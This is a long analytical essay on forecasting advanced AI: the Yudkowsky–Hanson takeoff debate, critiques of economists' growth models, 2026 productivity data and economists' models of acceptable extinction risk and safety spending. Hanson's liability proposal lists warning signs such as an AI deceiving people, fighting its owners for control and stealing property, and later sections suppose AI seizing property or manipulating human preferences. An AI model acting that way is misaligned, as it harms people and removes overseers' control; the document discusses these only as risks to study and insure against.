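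Yudkowsky's evidence that returns would not diminish too early came from evolution. Human brains are only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, and evolution produced that difference without needing more and more time for each step. He also thought the human brain had so many visible flaws that a designer could go well beyond it by correcting them.

Hanson replied that anyone can produce a curve that runs to infinity by modeling only two things that speed each other up. In real economies, dozens of factors change together, including several such loops, and the result is usually steady exponential growth. He also argued that seeing a system's flaws doesn't mean improvements are easy to find. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Even twenty insights that each doubled an AI's abilities would multiply them only about a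 millionfold, he argued, while an AI that began below the level of one person would have to outmatch billions of people.

This last exchange depends on whether intelligence comes mainly from a few deep design principles or from a lot of accumulated detail. If it comes from principles, one project could find them and get far ahead of everyone else. If it comes from detail, projects can buy and copy it from each other. Neither man could settle this by citing economic history or by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

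### Whose concepts to trust

Hanson defended his method by arguing that no description of a thing is deeper than the others, and that the right one depends on our purpose. His example was a hammer, though he was making a different point from Kaplan's or Maslow's. We need its length and the weight of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. For AI he chose the concepts of growth economics, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. He argued that we should first test new concepts on familiar questions, where we can check the answers.

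Hanson said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky answered that people choose such descriptions by picturing causes, even when they don't notice it. A thin pin ten feet long, for example, has little volume or mass but would be very annoying to carry. He then asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. This concession mattered because Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would be just as new.

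Hanson's best reply was to test Yudkowsky's theory on the past. Yudkowsky had written that history speeds up when an invention improves the process of invention, as writing and science did. Hanson pointed out that the great accelerations came with farming and industry, and that farming more plausibly led to writing than the reverse. When Yudkowsky said the causal chain was too complicated for such a test, Hanson wondered how he could then have much confidence in his theory.

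Both men noticed the influence of their fields. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought of farming when he listed major innovations, and took this as a sign of how his viewpoint differed from an economist's. He said he had not thought to derive predictions about growth rates either, partly because he was not an economist. He thought Hanson's forecasts had "a distinctly economic zeitgeist", in which AIs were sealed boxes that behaved like people but cost less to make. Hanson said that any model for forecasting the world economy has to leave out detail. These remarks are unusually direct evidence that a person's field shapes how he frames the problem, since each man, because of the questions he usually asked, left out something the other thought essential.

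Yudkowsky also accused Hanson of applying his standard unevenly. Hanson's own paper on economic growth with intelligent machines also used a new model for a world nobody had seen. Yudkowsky suspected that most economists would dismiss it as readily as his, in which case, he argued, it was unfair to reject only his for being untested. Hanson replied that growth specialists were the right people to judge, and that he had given more specific objections as well. They discussed consulting one of Hanson's colleagues, an economist who studied intelligence and growth. But Yudkowsky doubted that economists' standards would apply to minds unlike ours, so the choice of a referee depended on the question they were already arguing about.

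### From forecasts to remedies

If AI improves across a whole economy, developers will have time to learn caution from accidents, lawsuits and insurance premiums. In 2008 Hanson compared AI developers to people who raise pit bulls, and said they should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm.

He developed the idea in a later post, *Foom Liability*. Like the law professor Gabriel Weil, he compared AI to dynamite and pet tigers, and proposed strict liability, which applies even to careful owners. He added compulsory insurance and extra damages for accidents that resemble the start of a takeover. The formula is

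D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is what the owner pays and H is the harm to the victims. Policymakers would choose M, an amount above zero, and F, a multiplier above 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
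- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

If M is $1 million, F is 2 and an AI does $4 million of damage, the owner pays $5 million when none of the signs are present, $40 million when three are, and $1.28 billion when all eight are. No court can collect damages after human extinction, so Hanson wanted to punish near misses, which he assumed would be far more common than the catastrophe itself. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a similar argument for punitive damages when an AI does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

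Hanson wrote that he was less worried than some people about extreme scenarios in the near term, but wanted a policy that would work reasonably well whoever was right. Yudkowsky commented that he "could see it actually helping" if the rules applied worldwide. So Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, his best-known opponent on this question, both saw some merit in the same policy, though they disagreed about the danger.

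The remedy is still much weaker if Yudkowsky's forecast is right. An AI that goes from harmless to unstoppable within weeks may produce no near misses. Insurers who don't believe AI could advance that suddenly will also charge too little for the risk, much as the over-optimistic developers in Guerreiro and colleagues' model expect to pay very little tax.

Hanson also advocates prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He told companies that such markets could forecast distant events, but that they should test the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. A market might help estimate how fast AI will advance, but it would be less useful for forecasting the worst outcome, human extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

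In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed that researchers learn how to give an AI the right goals before anyone built one that could improve itself. He wanted a design that would provably keep its goals through a billion rounds of self-modification. He thought testing would not be enough, because a single mistake could be fatal. Hanson warned that most people who took such a plan seriously would regard building an AI to take over the world as an act of war, even if its goals were kind.

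By 2022 Yudkowsky had lost hope in his own proposed solution. In a post dated April Fool's Day, he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI president Nate Soares call for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

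### How much their fields explain

The law of the instrument, the tendency to overvalue familiar tools, fits Hanson fairly well, since insurance and betting markets are economists' tools. It fits Yudkowsky badly, since he had spent most of his career on alignment research but came to favour a treaty, which was outside his field, because he no longer expected the research to succeed in time.

Their careers also complicate the idea that their fields explain their disagreement. Hanson trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, including work on AI, before he became an economist. His official George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists articles in journals of political philosophy, prediction markets and medicine. He based his forecast mainly on growth economics, but he also drew on what he had seen of AI research, where he thought people kept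 rearranging a few old design ideas. He drew the same conclusion from both fields, so we can't tell how much economics contributed. He may also have moved into economics because he already thought like an economist.

Yudkowsky has no formal training in any field, so a degree cannot explain his views. He did belong to a small community with its own concepts and habits, which may shape people's views as an academic field does. But he changed his mind about the danger while working on the same subject. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he began his career trying to build AGI and turned to safety when he realised how hard AGI would be to control.

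Neither man was typical of the field he seemed to speak for. Few economists expect the world economy to double every month, and Hanson remarked in 2008 that most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky. An economist and a computer scientist picked at random would probably have disagreed much less dramatically. The debate is good evidence that concepts shape forecasts, but it only weakly supports the claim that a person's field determines which concepts they use.

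### Who has been right so far

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an online essay, compares the two men's predictions. It takes them all from their debate, since using a single document leaves less room to pick only the good or bad ones. The results are mixed. Hanson expected brain emulations to come before other human-level AI, but they are still not close to being built. He also took seriously a future of many specialised AIs, whereas Yudkowsky argued that a machine could not match people at one demanding job without being able to learn many others. Today's leading models are general, which favours Yudkowsky's view.

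Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most, and thought a small team could supply them. The development of today's models has been closer to what Hanson expected, because large companies built them with enormous amounts of data and computing power, and sell them to the public as they improve. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that AI advanced and generalised faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson.

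Yudkowsky has not become less worried. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states his position. Its critics object more to the reasoning than to the forecast of rapid progress. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

The central question is still open, because AI has only recently become good enough to speed up its own development. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people now think a takeoff could happen overnight, since experiments and training take time. In one case it considers, three years of progress happen in one, and 10 million digital workers become about 270 million. The number of workers would double roughly every two and a half months, which is closer to Hanson's forecast for the whole economy than to a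 takeover within weeks.

Economists have also written about Yudkowsky's feedback loop. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, notes that leading AI companies plan to use their models to develop the next ones, and that this may set off an intelligence explosion. Hanson will have been right about the point that divided him and Yudkowsky most if rival companies keep pace with one another as that happens, and Yudkowsky will have been right if one company's AI leaves all the others behind.

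## Whether economics misleads its practitioners about advanced AI

Few other economists share Robin Hanson's expectation of explosive growth, and Steven Byrnes thinks their training is part of the reason. In August 2025 he described four habits of thought that economics courses teach and that he believes fail when applied to AGI. Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI alignment, published a related criticism in February 2026, aimed more at economists' models than at their courses. Both criticisms are about forecasts, but a mistaken forecast can also lead economists to propose the wrong remedies.

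### Four habits that Byrnes blames on economics

Economists usually divide the inputs to production into labour, which people supply, and capital, which people own. A tractor, for example, is capital. It makes a farmer more productive but can't learn a new trade or decide what to plant. Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and doing research. That is much more like a worker than a tractor, except that it isn't made of flesh and blood. Byrnes thinks this difference leads economists to call it capital, and then to assume without noticing that it will behave like other capital.

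Courses also teach students to expect a market to settle at a price where supply matches demand. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025), Byrnes argued that the market for AGI could not settle at such a price, because two well-tested principles would conflict. One is that the amount of work in an economy is not fixed, so when a population grows, people find new things to do and wages hold up in the long run. The other is that goods tend to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would cost more for a few weeks or months, and then new factories would bring the price back down.

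AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured good. Manufacturers would profit by making more of it when its price is high, and AGIs would profit by finding new work to do when its price is low, which would raise demand again. Byrnes expects supply and demand to keep pushing each other up until the economy is growing by far more than 100% a year. Economists also have good historical reasons to think such growth absurd, so he calls this a trilemma in which they must give up one of three principles they trust.

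A reader objected that economists can already describe markets that balance every day while they grow, and that shortages of chips or electricity could hold AGI back. Byrnes agreed that growth would not be infinite, but expected AGIs to redesign products around any scarce part. The point about markets is correct but barely weakens his forecast. The point about shortages is more serious, because an economy that needs many inputs can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input, and Byrnes does not estimate how quickly anyone could build the power stations and chip factories.

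Byrnes objects that economists treat growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces, as a measure of how much the world has changed. He thinks AGI could transform the world without raising GDP much, if the new technology were cheap while regulation kept other things expensive. Some economists share his doubts about the measure. Phil Trammell of Stanford University says in Epoch AI's interview *Economics of AI* that real GDP "is not a quantity". A reader of Byrnes's post replied that AGI would have to transform many industries to transform the world, and that real GDP would then reflect the change.

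Byrnes considers the last habit the most important. Introductory courses show that two parties do better by trading than by living apart, but a party with enough power may do best of all by killing the other and taking its property. People who know the history of colonialism, or have seen films about robots, ask what an AGI would want and who would have the weapons. Byrnes thinks that because nobody worries about the motives of a factory machine, economics students learn to stop asking these questions.

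*The economics of transformative AI*, a talk by an economist, fits his description fairly well. The speaker starts from the standard formula, in which capital and labour combine to produce output, then discusses growth, jobs and inequality. The speaker regrets having little to say about alignment. This may be a blind spot, but it may also be a sensible division of labour, since the speaker raised the subject and admitted having little to add. Other economists have included human extinction in cost-benefit models.

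### The assumptions that Kulveit says economists leave unstated

Kulveit describes economic modelling as reducing the world to about ten numbers and a few equations. He thinks economists usually get the mathematics right, and that the hard part is deciding what to leave out. Some omissions do little harm while all the participants are human, so economists seldom mention them, but he argues that advanced AI could make several of them matter.

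- Models assume that consumers are human. If AI systems own wealth and spend it on goals of their own, output can soar without making any person better off.
- Models assume that people's preferences are fairly stable and serve their own interests. Kulveit compares people living alongside far more capable AI with a five-year-old, whose parents can change what she wants by pressing her or just by explaining the consequences.
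- Models assume secure property. In practice, owning something often means that a state or company keeps a row about it in a database, and it stays yours only while somebody is able and willing to enforce the claim.
- Models assume that one can count the participants in a market. AI systems may copy themselves, split and merge, so it may be unclear how many competitors there are.

Kulveit accepts narrow models when their makers state plainly where they apply, but he objects when people present them as forecasts. The paper usually includes caveats, but the summaries and posts that most people read leave them out. In his example, a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and any wrong one would overturn the result. The forecast has a 0.6¹⁰ chance of holding, or about 0.6%.

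That figure treats the ten assumptions as independent. If they were either all true or all false, the chance would be 60%. Several of Kulveit's assumptions are probably connected, because an AI system that can seize property can probably also influence what people want and spend money on its own behalf. The calculation is a fair warning about long chains of assumptions, but it doesn't measure how unreliable any actual forecast is.

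A sympathetic reader asked Kulveit for models whose conclusions fail once AI systems become consumers or shape human preferences. The reader said that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a shrinking share of income for workers, seem to hold in both cases. Kulveit named two works from his footnotes and referred the reader to critiques of them written by Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model. The objection seems right about growth and wages. It is weaker against claims about welfare, because an economy can't make people richer if AI systems consume most of what it produces.

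### Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity

One of the two works is a calculation that the economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, over ten years. He used a result called Hulten's theorem, which in this case gives a very short formula:

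productivity gain = share of the economy that AI affects × average cost saving there

He filled it in as follows.

1. About 20% of the economy's work, by value, consists of tasks that AI could help with or take over, according to Eloundou and colleagues.
2. AI will be worth using for about 23% of that work within ten years. This figure comes from research by Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy.
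3. In experiments with writers and customer-service staff, AI saved about 27% of labour costs on average.
4. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.
5. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are fairly easy to learn and judge. AI will probably save less on work where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

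The result depends heavily on the inputs. If companies used AI for all of the 20% and it halved their costs there, the same formula would give a gain of 10%, about 15 times as large. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied the same framework with newer figures and estimated a gain of about 1.5% by 2035. The formula is also an approximation that works only for small changes. If AI halved the cost of everything, the economy could produce twice as much, a gain of 100%, but the formula would give 50%.

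Maxwell Tabarrok's *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper is that it claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. Acemoglu's formula counts savings on tasks that already exist, so it misses new products and faster scientific research. Byrnes complains that Acemoglu assumed, without discussion, that nobody would invent within ten years a kind of AI that goes far beyond today's language models. Byrnes says the assumption is acceptable and might be correct, but belongs in the paper's first sentence or title. Kulveit puts the chance that the paper's central assumptions hold at about one in a thousand, but doesn't show how he arrived at that number.

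Acemoglu did write in his summary that the theorem applies so long as AI works by saving costs on individual tasks. A careful economist would see how this limits the forecast, but a minister who reads that AI will add less than 1% to productivity probably wouldn't. Economists can also reach a different number without leaving their field. According to the essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, Acemoglu's forecast amounts to about 0.1% of extra GDP growth a year, while the investment bank Goldman Sachs forecasts about 1.5%.

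### What a person could earn beside cheap AI

Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Some economists infer from it that people will always have paid work. Kulveit answers that the principle can be true even if human work is worth almost nothing.

| | Good A per hour | Good B per hour | A given up to make one B |
|---|---|---|---|
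| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The AI is better at making both A and B, but the person gives up less A to make each B. If the number of AIs is fixed, the person should make B and trade it for A. In an hour, the person can make either one unit of A or half a unit of B, and at a price of six A for each B, the half unit buys three A. The AI's owner also gains, because the owner trades three A for the half unit of B, and the AI would have had to give up five A to make it.

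Now suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour. A copy makes ten units of B in that hour, so each unit costs 10 cents, and nobody will pay more than 5 cents for the half unit the person makes in an hour. If the person makes A instead, an hour's output is worth only 1 cent. The person still has a comparative advantage in B, but the AI's owner no longer has to give up any A to get more B, because another copy can make it.

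Five cents would buy five units of A, more than the person could make alone, so trade still helps if A and B are all the person needs. But the person also needs things that extra copies of an AI can't make cheaper, such as land. If food and rent cost $20 a day, the person would have to work 400 hours to pay for one day. Hiring somebody also takes time and trouble, and Kulveit thinks that could push the value of such work to zero. He notes that very young children are not employable in a modern economy, even though in theory they can have a comparative advantage too.

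In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo used a formal model to reach a similar conclusion, that once computers can do all valuable work, wages move towards the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. In the example, the AI needs three minutes to do what the person does in an hour, and three minutes cost 5 cents. If computing power were so scarce that an hour of AI cost $1,000, the person could earn up to $50 an hour. Wages could therefore hold up for a while and fall later. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes guesses that AGI would eventually cost well under 10 cents an hour. At that price, the person's hour would be worth less than half a cent.

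People might still find work that customers or the law reserve for humans. Daniel Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* explains that machines will not necessarily do every task, even if they are better than people at all of them. One reader of Byrnes's January post mentioned notaries, jurors and entertainers for the rich. Byrnes replied that jobs serving human customers only move money between people, so some people would need another source of wealth, such as shares in AI companies or government payments.

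The two versions of the example call for different remedies. With a fixed number of AIs, retraining the person to make B is good advice because it triples their income. If AIs can be copied cheaply, retraining raises their income from 1 cent an hour to 5 cents, and who owns the AIs and whether the government taxes them matter far more. An economist who learned only the first version might well recommend the wrong remedy. But Restrepo worked out the second with ordinary economics, so a trained economist can see the problem once they accept that AI could do all the work.

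### Training or expectations

Many economists do not accept that, and some of Byrnes's readers thought this was the whole disagreement. One argued that economists leave out AI systems that start businesses or stage coups because they don't expect AI to be able to do such things, not because they confuse it with factory machines. The reader quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes had criticised for misunderstanding the subject. Cowen had written that AI was partly like extra labour and partly like extra capital, and that neither description was adequate.

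Economists' caution also has a good record. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* notes that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none changed the trend. Computer chips improved by about 40% a year while the economy grew by 2% or 3%, so a forecast in 1990 that computers would make the economy grow ten times as fast would have been wrong.

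The essay explains this record with a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones:

productivity = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/λ)

Here ρ is the share of tasks that only people can do, λ is how many times more productive AI is than people at the rest, and productivity without AI is 1. If people must still do half the tasks, even an infinitely fast AI can only double productivity, because those tasks take as long as before. If λ is 100, productivity rises about ninefold when people do 10% of the tasks, fiftyfold when they do 1%, and a hundredfold when they do none.

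An economist who expects some tasks to resist automation and an AI researcher who expects none to could therefore use the same equation and get very different answers. All the technologies of the past 150 years left people with plenty to do, so the historical record is good evidence about AI that does the same, but much weaker evidence about AI that could do everything. As one of Byrnes's readers remarked, economists also tend to look back only about a century, and growth over all of human history looks more like an explosion.

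Byrnes answered that he did not object to economists who say that real AGI would have enormous effects but don't expect it soon. He objected when they treat their doubts as obvious, because they are then taking a side in a technical dispute among AI experts without expertise of their own. He mainly criticized economists who have never considered the possibility of AGI. He thinks they are so used to assuming that nothing like AGI happens in real economies that they treat this rule as proof against it. He conceded that he might have misjudged what some of them were thinking.

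One could distinguish a blind spot from a difference in expectations by asking economists to suppose that AGI exists and say what follows. Those who only doubt that it is coming should be able to answer well, while those with the blind spot Byrnes describes would treat AGI as a better kind of tool. Restrepo supposed that AGI exists and did not describe a tool. But he chose to write about AGI, and economists who choose that subject are probably the least likely to have the blind spot. A 2026 survey of economists is a better guide to the rest of the profession than Restrepo's work or Byrnes's conversations.

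Restrepo's main conclusions are about growth, wages and workers' share of income, and do not cover whether AI systems would respect anybody's property. This gives some support to Kulveit's view that even economists who take AGI seriously drop one familiar assumption and keep others. But the charge applies to others too. Byrnes himself assumed free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover when he set out his trilemma, though he called those assumptions highly dubious, which is the kind of warning he wants economists to give.

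### Economists who study AGI and the journals that judge them

Susskind recalls that in 2017 a group of eminent researchers dismissed such speculation, writing that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction. He says this scepticism has weakened a great deal in recent years and that economists are producing more formal work on AGI. An earlier draft by Restrepo cites 2023 papers by Trammell and Anton Korinek and 2024 papers by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that in many ways AI would be as big as the Industrial Revolution.

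Critics disagree about how far such work answers the charge. Kulveit named Korinek as the best example of an economist who avoids the mistakes he describes, but his two targets were Acemoglu and Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He put the chance that the central assumptions of Trammell's work hold at about one in a hundred. Byrnes worries that economists can't imagine AGI. Trammell's work is evidence against that, but Kulveit uses it as evidence that economists imagine AGI too narrowly. Kulveit wished that more than five to ten economists were working seriously on these questions.

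The economist Jakub Growiec accepts much of what both critics say. He reports that most of his colleagues tacitly assume AI will always be a tool that people use. His own models replace capital and labour with hardware, which does physical work, and software, which processes information. A forklift and a porter's muscles count as hardware, while a computer program and an accountant's brain count as software. In this scheme AGI is software that can do everything brains do, so economists don't have to classify it as a worker or a machine.

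Growiec puts much of the blame on academic journals. In reply to Kulveit, he wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups, that editors play safe, and that publishing on transformative AI is "a nightmare". A paper that makes a small change to an established model is much easier to publish, but in his view will probably be irrelevant or misleading. Kulveit also suspects other pressures, including a taste for surprising results and attractive mathematics. He thinks some economists reach a conclusion by intuition and then, often without realising it, choose a model that supports it.

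If Growiec is right, economists could publish cautious models of AI without holding cautious beliefs about it. This would be neither a training effect nor a selection effect, because economists' views would not have to differ from those of people in other fields. The solution would also be different, since journals could change what economists publish a good deal by inviting papers on AGI, while rewriting university courses might change nothing.

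Growiec is describing his own experience, and authors are not neutral judges of why journals reject their papers. Some economists have done well by studying advanced AI. Korinek, for example, holds positions at Brookings and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and advises Anthropic on economics. But these successes don't show how many other economists gave up, and an unusual paper is less risky for an established professor than for someone who still needs a permanent job.

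### US productivity and AI capabilities by late 2026

If AI were already transforming the economy, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and the Polish business daily Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) give the bureau's figures for earlier periods.

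| Period | Growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% a year |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Growth has been faster since 2019 than before, but the period begins three years before ChatGPT, and growth slowed after 2024 as AI improved and spread. (The 3.6% in The Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth, expressed as an annual rate.) In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI had probably had little effect on overall productivity so far, and that the recent improvement had older causes. They found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, though they did most of their analysis in June 2026.

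AI's effect on productivity is easier to find in industries close to the technology. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The bottleneck model suggests why this growth hardly shows in the national figures. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so automating all of it would raise GDP by about 2% unless it also sped up other industries.

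These numbers fit economists' expectation of slow gains, but they can't confirm Acemoglu's estimate. A gain of 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, far smaller than the 0.9-point fall in productivity growth between 2024 and 2025. His estimate is also for total factor productivity, while these numbers measure output per hour, which also rises when companies give their workers more equipment. The numbers don't disprove Goldman Sachs's much higher forecast either, because it was for the decade after businesses adopt AI widely.

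Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Restrepo's model, that share falls towards zero under AGI. But many things besides AI affect labour's share, and Carollo and colleagues found only small and mixed effects of AI on the labour market.

AI's abilities have changed much faster than the economy. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the length of the software tasks models can complete had doubled about every seven months. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. By late 2026, the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

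Acemoglu took his estimate of AI's cost savings from experiments with models much weaker than today's, so at least that input now looks out of date. His critics were right that an estimate for the next ten years needed to allow for better AI. So far the economists have been right that companies would be slow to use AI.

The same productivity figures are a poor test of Byrnes's view. His forecast of explosive growth is about AGI, meaning AI that can run a company for years without help, and the 2026 figures come from an economy with weaker systems. He also argues that a transformation might not show up in GDP. If AI takes over much more work in the next few years and growth stays near 2%, Acemoglu could say his forecast was right, and Byrnes could say GDP was the wrong measure.

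## Economists' models of how much AI risk to accept

Since 2023, several economists have weighed the growth that AI might bring against the risk of human extinction, which they treat as a very large loss with some probability. Steven Byrnes complained that economics courses teach students not to ask whether an AI might kill people and take what they own, but these economists have modelled roughly that outcome.

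Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked how long society should use a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. He set out his answer in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which the journal American Economic Review: Insights published in 2024. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption at a rate of g a year, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. Society should keep using AI until

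v = g/δ

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so v is now about 6.

Suppose that g is 10%, δ is 1% and v is 6. Another year of AI makes everyone 10% richer for good. It also brings a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times what people consume, which is an expected loss of 6% of consumption. The loss is smaller than the gain, so society should continue. But Jones assumes that v rises as people get richer. When v reaches 10, the expected loss equals the 10% gain, and society should stop.

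How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. It is the same as η in the climate economists' discount rate. If γ is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

With today's consumption set at c = 1, logarithmic utility gives v = 6 + ln c. For v to reach 10, ln c must reach 4, so people must become about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. If γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after only four and a half years.

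| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The equation and the AI forecast are the same in every row. One economist's answer still ranges from two years of AI to forty, depending only on γ, which has nothing to do with computers. If economists disagree about γ, comparing the average economist with the average engineer could hide much larger disagreements among economists.

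The answer is just as sensitive to the level of danger, and Jones says he made up his figures for that. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not start, even with logarithmic utility. The same is true if δ stays at 1% but growth is only 5%. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a talk to Stanford alumni, Jones argued that bottlenecks will delay AI's benefits while its harms could come quickly. By his rule, an economist who expects little growth from AI should accept less risk. But Jones also thinks growth and danger go together, since an AI that could transform living standards is the kind most likely to threaten humanity.

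### Infinite wealth and longer lives

If γ is 2, well-being in Jones's example is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Jones also calculated the largest risk worth taking in a second model, where the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment society adopts AI.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
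|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For a cautious society, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth, but halving the death rate would justify accepting a much larger risk from AI. This is because longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the extra weight lowers it from 7% to 3%, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. Few people would take a 91% chance of extinction for the sake of their descendants, which is a reason to distrust at least one of the assumptions.

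Jones mostly assumes that γ is above 1. He does so partly because, if it is 1 or less, any chance of survival justifies gambling on infinite consumption, which he finds "unappealing". Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a value above 1, because most studies of individuals' behaviour support that.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York disagreed with Jones in the slides *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He cited research in which the value people put on their lives rises more slowly than their incomes, which implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. If γ is 0.5, v in Jones's first example falls from 6 towards 2 as people get richer, and never reaches 10. Society would then never stop using AI, although its chance of surviving would shrink towards zero. Both sides rely on empirical studies, but the people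 in those studies were not making choices about extinction.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumed that AI will be developed and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones compared this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

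The $100,000 is the most that society should pay to remove the whole risk, so Jones also had to assume how much spending would reduce it. In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, he concluded that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year. He then ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. Jones did not count future generations in any of these figures.

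Jones's main estimate, 15.8% of GDP, looks far too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending that much for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that cut is worth only about $33,000 per person. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the full value of the lives saved with one year of spending instead of ten. If all ten years were counted, the main case would not justify any spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

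Safety work could still be an excellent investment if it is more effective than Jones assumed. In his 2026 talk, he said it was easy to justify spending $100 billion a year on it, about a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years, that would cost each American about $3,000, and it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. Economists have no special way of knowing whether it would, so they need that estimate from people who study how AI systems fail.

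The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compared Jones's figures with government spending on defence against asteroids. She estimated that the United States had spent about $3 billion and thereby lowered each American's risk of death over ten years by about 12 in a million. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the value Jones would use for a life over the same period. Spending may be this low because people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or because they find small probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier leaves both possibilities open, but agrees with Jones that society should invest much more in reducing AI risk.

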